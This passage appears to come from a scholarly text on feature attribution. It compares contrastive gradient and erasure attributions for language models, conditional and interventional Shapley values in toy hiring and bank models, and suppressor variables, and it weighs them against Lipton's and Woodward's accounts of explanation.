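Yin and Neubig adapted three methods, each of which treats a token as a vector $x_i$. Write $s_t$ for the score of the target, the word to be explained, and $s_f$ for the score of the foil. The contrastive gradient norm takes the gradient of $s_t - s_f$ with respect to $x_i$ and adds up the absolute values of its components, so it has no sign. Contrastive gradient times input multiplies the same gradient by $x_i$. Contrastive erasure replaces the token's vector with zeros, giving the input $x_{\neg i}$, and measures how much the gap shrinks:

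$$\big(s_t(x) - s_f(x)\big) - \big(s_t(x_{\neg i}) - s_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

A model with two features and three possible outputs shows the effect of the foil. Let the scores be

$$A = 2x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad B = 3x_2, \qquad C = 2x_1$$

At $x = (1, 1)$, the scores of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 5, 3 and 2, and their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Gradient times input and erasure agree here because the scores are linear. For $A$ alone, both methods attribute 2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. For $A$ rather than $B$, the difference in scores is $2x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. For $A$ rather than $C$, the difference is $3x_2$, so $x_2$ gets 3 and $x_1$ gets 0. Both contrastive attributions are correct, even though each identifies a different feature as the only reason for the same output.

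An attribution with a named foil still needs a reference. Erasure, for instance, compares each token with a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word.

### Adding the same function to every score

Suppose someone changes the model by adding the same function $c(x)$ to all its scores. Every term in the softmax is then multiplied by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k + c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c(x)}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

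The new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input, but the attribution of a single score changes, as the table shows for two choices of $c(x)$.

| Added to every score | Score of $A$ | $A$ alone: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $A$ rather than $B$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $A$ rather than $C$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2x_1 + 3x_2$ | 2, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| $-3x_2$ | $2x_1$ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
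| $-5x_2$ | $2x_1 - 2x_2$ | 2, −2 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |

Depending on the version, $x_2$ is the main reason for $A$, no reason at all, or a reason against it. The contrastive lists stay the same because $c(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The same change can be made to real networks. In most of them, the last layer multiplies an internal vector by one row of weights per output, so adding the same vector to every row adds the same function to every score. Networks are usually trained only to give good probabilities, which this change does not affect, so all such versions fit the data equally well.

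This gives a test for error. An attribution meant to explain a probability must be the same for any two models that give the same probabilities for all inputs. The attribution of a single logit fails this test. It is still a correct account of the logit, so a pluralist can defend it as the answer to a question about that number. But it is a mistake to offer it as the reason why the model gave a word a high probability, and choosing a different reference does not help. The versions differ internally only in a part of the calculation that the softmax cancels. That part cannot be a reason for the probability, so an explanation of the probability should not reflect it.

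It is easy to confuse a claim about a word's logit with a claim about its probability. Yin and Neubig give the logit as an example of the output whose gradient they take, but in the caption to their "barking" example they describe the highlighted tokens as raising or lowering the word's probability. If the output is the logit, that description is not justified for the list without a foil.

One remedy is to attribute the logarithm of the probability. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this for whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens. A little calculus shows what that choice means for a single token:

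$$\frac{\partial \log p_A}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j p_j\, \frac{\partial (s_A - s_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope of the log-probability is the average of the contrastive slopes against every possible output, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. In the example it is 0.23 for $x_1$ and 0.13 for $x_2$. The feature $x_1$ ranks first because it separates $A$ from $B$, the more likely rival. The attribution of the logit ranked $x_2$ first, so someone who used it to explain the probability would get even the order of the features wrong.

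However, more than one attribution passes the test. Subtracting the average of all three scores from $A$ also removes any common function, and it gives 0.67 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. This reverses the order again because the average gives the unlikely $C$ as much weight as $B$. For a language model, equal weights would mean comparing "barking" mostly with words that make no sense in the sentence.

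### Whether a difference of scores meets Lipton's condition

Lipton requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart for the foil. Both outputs come from the same input, so no feature is present for one and absent for the other, but a feature's effect on each can differ. In the example, $x_2$ adds 3 to both $A$ and $B$, so its contrastive score is zero, consistent with Lipton's condition.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) defines a contrastive attribution as the target's attribution minus the foil's. For gradient times input, erasure, integrated gradients and Shapley values, this subtraction gives the same result as attributing the gap between the two words' scores, but for the gradient norm it does not. If a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the target and (0, 1) for the foil, each has an L1 norm of 1 and the norms differ by 0, but the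 gradient of the gap is (1, −1), which has an L1 norm of 2. The paper's formula for this method takes the norm of the gap's gradient, so it departs from the paper's general definition.

Philosophers had a similar dispute, which Miller recounts in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the second question calls for full explanations of both P and not-Q, which is more than the person asking wanted. Miller likewise objects to programs that give two complete explanations.

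Contrastive attribution avoids this objection because it gives the reader one list, in which shared influences have cancelled out. The common-function argument also counts against the sceptic's description. Only the difference between the two original lists explains anything about the words' probabilities, because the difference between two logits is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

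Contrastive scores still match Lipton's condition only loosely. His condition is either met or not, while scores come in degrees. If a fourth output had the score $D = 2x_1 + x_2$, then $x_2$ would get a contrastive score of 2 for $A$ rather than $D$, even though it supports both. A contrastive score also doesn't separate a reason for the target from a reason against the foil. If we subtract $2x_1$ from every score in the example, $x_1$ no longer adds anything to $A$ but takes 2 away from $B$. The probabilities don't change, so if $A$ and $B$ are the only outputs, nothing in the model's behaviour favours one description over the other. The condition therefore makes sense only if the fact to be explained is that $A$ scored higher than $B$, not that $A$ had a high score.

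Miller also asks for the value a variable would have needed for the foil to occur. The attribution for "barking" highlights "dog" but does not show which word in its place would have led to "crying".

### Contrasts between the classes of a classifier

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) derived the gap between two scores from the last layer of a text classifier. That layer receives the text as a vector $z$ and gives each class $k$ a score $w_k \cdot z$, where $w_k$ is the class's vector of weights. The gap between the scores of the predicted class $t$ and the foil $f$ is $u \cdot z$, where $u = w_t - w_f$. They project $z$ onto $u$, which discards everything in $z$ that does not affect the gap.

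In a footnote, they explain that directions at right angles to $u$ support both classes equally. Dropping these directions therefore preserves the gap between the two logits, but it can change the logits themselves, so the footnote's claim that it influences neither logit needs a small correction. In the example above, with $x$ in the role of $z$, the vector $u$ for $A$ and $B$ is (2, 0), and dropping $x_2$ lowers both logits by 3.

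To score a word, they mask it and measure how the predicted class's share of the two probabilities changes, with $p$ for the probabilities before masking and $q$ for those after:

$$\delta = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} - \frac{q_t}{q_t + q_f}$$

Each share depends only on the gap, so $\delta$ passes the common-function test and is the same with or without the projection. In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $A$'s share against $B$ from 0.88 to 0.50, so $\delta$ is 0.38. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives a $\delta$ of 0. Setting an input to zero is an actual intervention, so $\delta$ also fits Woodward's theory better than a gradient does.

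Jacovi and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, they put "Indeed," before the second sentence of every entailment and "Though," before all the others. The prefix separates entailment from the other two classes, but not contradiction from neutral. The method should therefore rank the prefix first when entailment is the prediction or the foil, and some other word first otherwise. It did so in 98.45% of cases, and in 96.9% and 96.1% when they marked contradiction or neutral, respectively, in a similar way. A list made without a foil could not do this, because its top word is the same whichever alternative the reader has in mind.

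The foil also mattered in a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. When the model predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered that label's share against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, but lowered its share against "composer" by only 0.02 points. About 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The model apparently used signs of gender to tell the two similar jobs apart, which is relevant to checking it for bias.

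Jacovi and colleagues found that, for several wrong answers about entailment, the explanation without a foil matched one of the contrastive explanations, usually the one with the correct label as the foil. They suggest that the explanation without a foil contains an implicit contrast. The formula for the log-probability makes this plausible, since one strong alternative can have most of the weight.

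### Tests against the rules of grammar

Yin and Neubig needed sentences for which they knew what should decide the next word, so they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For 12 types of pair, they wrote rules that pick out the deciding word, then checked how high each method ranked it in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The table gives the average of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked deciding word, so 1 would be perfect. Ranking the words at random gives 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo.

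| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On average, the foil helps every method, but most of the gains are small, and several results are hardly better than chance. The effect also varies widely between types of sentence. For sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", with "himself" as the foil, using the foil raised the result for gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", with "mice" as the foil, it lowered the result from 0.98 to 0.51. In the second example, the deciding word is "this", which comes right before the prediction. Gradient times input without a foil tends to give the word in that position its highest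 score anyway, so the 0.98 may owe more to the word's position than to any insight into the model. In GPT-2, the foil's advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, though for erasure in GPT-Neo the correlation was negative.

In Yin and Neubig's tests, using a foil improved all three attribution methods on all three measures when GPT-2 gave the grammatical word a higher probability, but the results were mixed when the ungrammatical word had the higher probability. The mixed results are weak evidence against using a foil, because a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the word that determines the correct form, and an accurate attribution would then rank that word low. The test measures how well attributions agree with the rules of English, which is evidence of their accuracy only to the extent that the model follows those rules.

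Yin and Neubig also grouped 10,000 possible foils by the input words that separated them from a given target. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. With "black", other colours formed one group, and words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "British" another. The input words that matter thus depend on the foil, and they vary with recognisable differences in grammar and meaning, as a pluralist would hope.

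### Whether people predict the model better

In their user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed to which word GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. Each student did this for 40 sentences with each of ten word pairs, for 4,000 guesses in all. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so the students could not succeed just by knowing English.

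| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| The same, with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| The same, with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig estimated the effect of the foil at 1.5 percentage points after allowing for differences between students and word pairs (p = 0.050, right at the usual limit of significance). The effect was clearer when GPT-2 was right (2.6 points, p = 0.005). When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when someone debugging it most needs an explanation, they found no significant effect, and the students did about as well as chance. For erasure, the foil increased the share of explanations rated useful by 18 points but the share of correct guesses by only 1.5, so the students' ratings are a poor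 guide to how much they learned.

The students had to choose between two words, but explanations without a foil don't address why the model chose one word rather than the other. It is therefore surprising that they did almost as well as explanations with a foil.

### Finding a foil for a real mistake

Grammar exercises supply the foil, but in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for foils in the mistakes that newer models make on standard benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. They worked mainly with open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. They attributed the gap between two logits using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the gap back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs in turn.

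For each failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and an alternative that would have kept it right. Four language models proposed the faulty token, and people checked the proposals that at least two of them agreed on. Substituting the alternative had to put the answer back on course. The faulty token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, so the failing model gave it at least 2.7 times the probability.

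| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures met Tan and colleagues' criteria, which were deliberately strict. Looser criteria would let in more cases, so the figures do not measure how often the attributions themselves are wrong, but they suggest that many failures have no single word at which a clear "rather than" question arises. Even among the failures that met the criteria, Tan and colleagues report that the attributions were informative for only some, and they conclude that the approach is "not universally applicable".

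## A hiring model and a correlated feature it never uses

Two attributions can disagree even when they explain the same output of the same model and use the same data, because their formulas treat missing features differently. Merrick and Taly show this with toy models that decide which applicants a moving company should hire. The models take two features, being male and being a good lifter, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first model hires all the men and nobody else, and the second hires only men who are good lifters.

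| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The applicant to be explained is a man who lifts well, and both models give him a 1.

### Two sets of scores from one table

To calculate Shapley values, one needs the expected output $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features. For the first model, the expected output is 0.9 when nothing is known, because 90% of applicants are men. It is 1 when the applicant is known to be a man, whether or not his lifting ability is also known. The two methods differ only when lifting ability alone is known. Conditional Shapley values use the average output for applicants who lift well, which is 1 because they are all men. Interventional Shapley values set lifting to 1 and let sex vary as it does among all applicants,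 which gives 0.9.

With two features there are two orders in which to add them, and each score is the average of two steps. The conditional scores are

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.9)+(1-1)\big] = 0.05, \qquad \phi_{\text{lifter}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.9)+(1-1)\big] = 0.05$$

and the interventional scores are

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.9)+(1-0.9)\big] = 0.10, \qquad \phi_{\text{lifter}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.9)+(1-1)\big] = 0$$

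Both pairs add up to 0.10, the difference between this applicant's output and the average, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either.

Merrick and Taly compare four methods on both models. SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, uses the conditional average in its defining equation. The other three, which also appeared in the loan example, are interventional and differ only in their reference distributions.

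| Method | First model: male, lifter | Second model: male, lifter |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as defined | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| QII | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The second model treats its two features alike, and the applicant has both, so Merrick and Taly find the unequal scores in the first three rows counterintuitive. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the same kind of inequality in a similar example. In their view, a value further from its average contributes more to an output's distance from the average. Only half of the applicants lift well, while 90% are men, so lifting sets this applicant apart more than his sex does. IME's reference has equal numbers of men and women, and of good and bad lifters, so its scores are equal. These differences come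 from the choice of comparison, and a pluralist can accept all of them. The first model's scores for lifting are harder to reconcile.

### Whether lifting causes the decision

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, quotes Woodward's definition of a direct cause. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ changes $Y$, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. The first model outputs 1 for all men and 0 for all women, however well they lift, so lifting ability is not a cause of its output. It is a cause of the second model's output, because a man's lifting ability determines whether that model hires him.

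Replacing any reference applicant's lifting value with this man's leaves the first model's output unchanged. The interventional score for lifting is therefore zero for every reference applicant and for any average over them. If "lifting contributed 0.05" means that lifting helped to cause the decision, the claim is false whatever the comparison group.

The conditional score of 0.05 arises because the calculation changes which applicants it averages over. Before anything is known, the average covers all applicants, a tenth of whom are women. Once lifting is known, it covers only good lifters, and the expected output rises because none of them are women. The score for lifting therefore isn't an average answer to questions of the form "Why this applicant but not that one?", which require the same reference applicants throughout.

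The conditional method can give lifting a score without violating the Shapley axiom that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game $v$ rather than to the model $f$. Lifting changes the conditional $v$ from 0.9 to 1, even though the model ignores it. The theorem that Shapley values are the only ones to satisfy the axioms therefore can't be used to choose between the two methods, because it applies only after someone has chosen $v$. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model uses only the first. When both are 1, the conditional method gives the unused feature the same score as the used one, 0.25.

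### What lifting reveals about the decision

The conditional score makes sense as a measure of evidence. Someone who knows the first model and the table of applicants, but nothing about this applicant, would expect an output of 0.9. Learning that the applicant was a good lifter would raise that expectation to 1, and learning the opposite would lower it to 0.8, because 40 of the 50 poor lifters in every 100 applicants are men. Lifting is therefore evidence about the output, although it has no influence on it. Learning about this applicant's lifting raises the expectation by 0.1 if it is learned first and by zero if the applicant's sex is already known, and the score of 0.05 is the average of the two.

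Van Fraassen's theory can accommodate this score, since a person may ask which facts about the applicant made the output more predictable. Lipton and Woodward both require a cause, and for them lifting, like the barometer's needle, is only evidence. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that when surgical interventions on a neural network fail, only non-causal explanations are available. Their argument doesn't support the conditional score here, because anyone can change lifting alone in the hiring model and see that the output doesn't change.

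Evidence about a model can still be valuable when the model uses a proxy. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so discriminated by race without mentioning it. A model that doesn't take race as an input can do the same by using the applicant's address. The interventional score for race is then zero, but the conditional score can be nonzero because race helps predict the address.

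Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this on health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero. When they included it among the features to be explained, its conditional score was nonzero, and the other features' scores became relatively smaller. They suggest using conditional scores to look for hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though they admit that a simple correlation analysis could also find it.

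A nonzero conditional score is weak evidence of such reliance, because a feature can get one by being correlated with something the model uses. The score also depends on which features the analyst includes, and even adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores. In the hiring example, conditional scores make discrimination harder to see. The first model uses only sex, but an auditor who saw two scores of 0.05 might think it gave equal weight to lifting. Merrick and Taly criticise conditional scores for this reason, and an employer accused of discrimination could cite such scores in its defence.

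Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on whether the aim is to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To illustrate the first aim, they used loan applications from Lending Club. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, then set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was expected because, for a linear model like the one in the rent example, a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output falls when one sets the feature to its average. The experiment shows only that conditional scores are a poor guide to the effect of such changes, and they could still be useful for other questions.

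Being true to the data matters more to a biologist who wants to learn about nature and cares little about the particular model. Chen and colleagues used lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the true features than interventional scores because they assigned credit to features the model had dropped. The biologist still needs other evidence to tell a true feature from one correlated with it.

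### Changing the form and changing the person

Even someone who wants only causal explanations has to decide what to intervene on. Suppose that everyone's income in thousands of dollars is exactly twice their years of education, and that a bank's model outputs the income it reads on the application form. The form also asks for education, but the model ignores it. The average applicant has 12 years of education and an income of 24, while one applicant has 16 years and an income of 32.

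If a clerk changes the years of education on her form from 16 to 12 and leaves her income alone, the model still returns 32. If she had completed only 12 years of education, and education determines income, she would earn 24 and the model would return 24. So education makes no difference to the output in the first case and a difference of 8 in the second. Both answers are true because they describe different changes, one to the model's input and one to the person.

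Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs that someone feeds to the algorithm. An intervention on some inputs leaves the rest as they were, so the rest keep their ordinary joint distribution. Writing $T$ for the inputs that are set and $\bar{T}$ for the others, they get

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

where $do$ marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. The right-hand side is the average that interventional Shapley values use. To calculate it, one needs to know how the inputs are distributed, but not whether education affects income in the real world.

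Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) drop this separation in *Causal Shapley Values*. They apply $do$ to the features in the world, so setting someone's education also changes their income if education affects income. They divide each score into a direct effect, which comes from the feature's own value, and an indirect effect, which comes through other features. They object that interventional Shapley values, which include only direct effects, give no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that affects the prediction only through other features.

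They calculate the scores for a model $\beta x_2$ that ignores $x_1$, where both features have mean zero and the mean of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The bank example is this case with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Measured from their means, the applicant's education is $x_1 = 4$ and her income is $x_2 = 8$. The table gives the scores, including those for a world in which family wealth determines both education and income, and education has no effect on income.

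| Kind of Shapley value | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 8 |
| Conditional | 4 | 4 |
| Causal, education determines income | 4 | 4 |
| The same, always adding education first | 8 | 0 |
| Causal, family wealth determines both | 0 | 8 |

The data and the model are the same in both worlds, so the conditional scores, which depend on nothing else, are the same too. If education determines income, they happen to match the causal scores. If family wealth determines both, more schooling would not have raised this woman's income, and her education did not raise the output by 4. Anyone who reads a conditional score as an effect on the person therefore assumes something about the world that cannot be confirmed from the data or the model.

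The fourth row comes from an asymmetric version that always adds causes before their effects. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between this and the third row may depend on context, since people often give most of the credit to the root cause in a chain of events. But they found a problem with the asymmetric version. One example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. Assuming only that the first feature comes before the second, without affecting it, changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second. This assumption changes no what-if answer, so Woodward's theory gives no reason for the scores to change.

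Woodward's theory doesn't favour Janzing over Heskes, since both use interventions, but it does require them to specify which variable they intervene on. Once they do, their scores for education no longer conflict. Specifying the variable doesn't justify the conditional score for lifting, though. Changing the lifting input has no effect on the first model's output, and neither does teaching an applicant to lift, because that doesn't change the applicant's sex.

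Heskes and colleagues also argue that interventional scores don't account for what people regard as normal. Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, and it is 13 degrees on both an autumn day and a winter day. Both days get the same scores, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Using other days in the same season as the reference would answer much of this objection. Temperature would then get a negative score in autumn and a positive one in winter, assuming that the model predicts more rentals on warmer days. Season would still get zero, which is correct for a model that doesn't use it.

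### Applicants who do not exist

Interventional Shapley values often require the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. Explaining the second hiring model, for example, requires its output for a woman who lifts well, though the company has no such applicant. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such cases, so its output for them may be irrelevant to real ones. In their example, a model is trained with a third feature that is always the product of the first two, and replacing the third feature alone almost always breaks that relationship. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* makes a similar objection to methods that splice data points together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that drawing every absent feature separately, as QII does, makes the problem worse, but that analysts rated this variant the clearest.

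Four hiring models show what such combinations add. The scores are again for the man who lifts well.

| Who the model hires | A woman who lifts well | Conditional: male, lifter | Interventional: male, lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | refused | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0 |
| Men and good lifters | hired | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Men who are good lifters | refused | 0.028, 0.472 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Good lifters | hired | 0.028, 0.472 | 0, 0.50 |

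The first two models agree with each other on every actual applicant, and so do the last two. Conditional scores are therefore the same within each pair, because they use only combinations of features that occur. That is acceptable if the aim is to explain how the company has treated its applicants so far. But someone investigating sex discrimination would want to know whether the company would hire a woman who lifts well, and the last two models make opposite decisions about her. Only the interventional scores reflect this difference. Such women certainly exist, even if none has applied, so a combination missing from the data may still be possible.

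The second model shows the risk of relying on feature combinations missing from the data. Among actual applicants, it hires all the men and none of the women. Yet its interventional score for sex is only half the first model's, because it would also hire a kind of woman who never applies, which benefits no actual applicant. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

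Whether an impossible combination is a legitimate intervention therefore depends on what one is explaining. In the bank example, nobody can have 12 years of education and an income of 32, but a clerk can enter those numbers, and the output will show that the model ignores education. Entering them is a proper intervention on the input but not on the person, because in the example any change to her education would also change her income.

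Testing a model only on cases that occur can make it impossible to identify what causes its output. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply Woodward's idea to features such as signs of disease in a chest X-ray. They infer from data which of these features affect the network's output, because its inputs are pixels. They assume that no value of one feature guarantees a particular value of another. The hiring data and the bank's data both violate that assumption. In the hiring data, for example, every good lifter is a man. When a model's inputs are the features themselves, one can enter the missing combination, in this case a woman who is a good lifter.

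### What lists of counterfactuals leave out

Baron examines a different kind of explanation, which lists the smallest changes to an input that would have led to another decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with $4,000 more in either income or savings. Baron asks whether such lists correctly identify the causes of the model's output, which he distinguishes from identifying causes in the world or what a person can control. He concludes that they always give some genuine causal information but may not give all of it.

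In Baron's example of an omission, a bank measures the size of changes so that any change of race counts as larger than a change to any other feature. Alex, a rejected applicant, gets a list that leaves out race, even if changing his race alone would have got him the loan. Everything on the list is true, but he can't tell from it whether he has grounds to contest the decision. Baron recommends a second list, compiled by testing every input and group of inputs with Woodward's definition. He admits that nobody has shown that this is computationally feasible.

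Baron also relies on testing groups of inputs to defend the claim that the lists always contain genuine causal information. If changing several inputs together reverses the decision, he counts the group as a cause and each of its members as part of a cause. He also recommends grouping inputs that can't vary independently. Testing groups this way can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Among the hiring company's actual applicants, the first model rejects only women who lift poorly. Changing the hired man's inputs to match theirs alters both features and reverses the decision, so lifting is part of a cause by Baron's definition.

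One could require every member of the group to be necessary for the change. Lifting would fail this condition, since changing the man's sex alone is enough. But checking this requires running the model on a woman who lifts well, the combination that grouping was supposed to avoid. Baron's guarantee therefore applies to groups of features, but not necessarily to each feature in them.

### Programs that calculate something else

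Some programs also calculate a different quantity from the one in their definition. Kumar and colleagues list both quantities for several methods. KernelSHAP and an earlier method, Shapley sampling values, are defined with the conditional average but estimate the interventional one, because they treat the features as independent. For the first hiring model, KernelSHAP's definition gives scores of 0.05 and 0.05, while its calculation gives 0.10 and 0. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this error, because the calculation converges on the interventional scores.

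Janzing and colleagues think the program is right and the definition is wrong. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by moving its results closer to the conditional average. Someone who wanted to measure evidence would think the opposite. A pluralist can agree with either side about which quantity is more useful, but must still count the mismatch as an error, because the definition states which question the scores are supposed to answer.

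TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, has a less obvious mismatch. Kumar and colleagues list its conditional version as estimating the conditional average, but also note that it can't credit a feature the trees don't use. If the first hiring model is a tree with a single split on sex, knowing that someone lifts well doesn't change TreeSHAP's estimate of 0.9. TreeSHAP therefore gives sex a score of 0.10 and lifting a score of 0, while the conditional definition gives each 0.05.

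By 2026 software had moved towards the interventional average, but researchers still disagreed. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP use this average by default. The paper accepts that it has a sound causal interpretation, but objects that it relies on unrealistic inputs and can exaggerate the importance of correlated features. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adopts the interventional definition and mentions the conditional one as an alternative. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) still describes the interventional version as a simplification that assumes independent features, a view Janzing and colleagues had tried to correct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions in an audit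 of four prediction tasks based on US census data.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. That is right as a general rule, though the versions can agree for a single applicant, as they do for the model that hires men and good lifters. Sarpong and Commey also think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is too permissive for someone who has already claimed that lifting influenced the first hiring model, because the claim is false whichever axioms they prefer.

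Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores, but the usual labels may not be enough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares "marginal" with "interventional" TreeSHAP, whereas Janzing and colleagues treat marginal and interventional averages as the same thing for a model's inputs. The paper states that its results apply to the software's interventional mode and don't settle how conditional attributions behave in theory. Stating the formula for $v(S)$ and the data used to estimate it would reduce confusion.

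## A feature the model uses that carries no information about the target

In the hiring example, lifting ability was evidence about the output of a model that never used it. The reverse can also happen, because a model can depend on a feature that, on its own, carries no information about what the model predicts. Let $y$ be the target, meaning the quantity the model should predict, and let $d$ be a disturbance that is independent of $y$. The model receives

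$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

and outputs $x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $y$. Nobody could predict $y$ from $x_2$ alone, but the model needs $x_2$ to remove the disturbance from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease that is equally common in men and women. A physiological marker for the disease has a different normal level in each sex, so a model needs a patient's sex to interpret the marker. For example, let $y$ be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let half the patients be men and half of each sex be ill. The marker is $y + 1$ in men and $y - 1$ in women. Sex is coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and the model subtracts this value from the marker.

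A marker of 0 then means that a man is healthy but a woman is ill. The best diagnosis from the marker alone is right for 75% of patients, and a diagnosis from sex alone is no better than chance, but a diagnosis from both is always right. The table gives the Shapley values for each kind of patient. The reference is all patients, so the average output is 0.

| Patient | Marker | Sex entry | Output | Interventional: marker, sex | Conditional: marker, sex |
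|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Ill woman | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Healthy woman | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For an ill woman, the interventional method attributes the whole diagnosis to her sex, while the conditional method divides the credit equally between her sex and her marker. Learning her sex doesn't change the expected output if her marker is unknown, but it reveals the diagnosis if her marker is already known to be 0.

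### Why some researchers call the score an error

Stefan Haufe, a researcher in Berlin, and his colleagues hold that a suppressor should not get a score at all. They propose a necessary condition for calling a feature $X_j$ important:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

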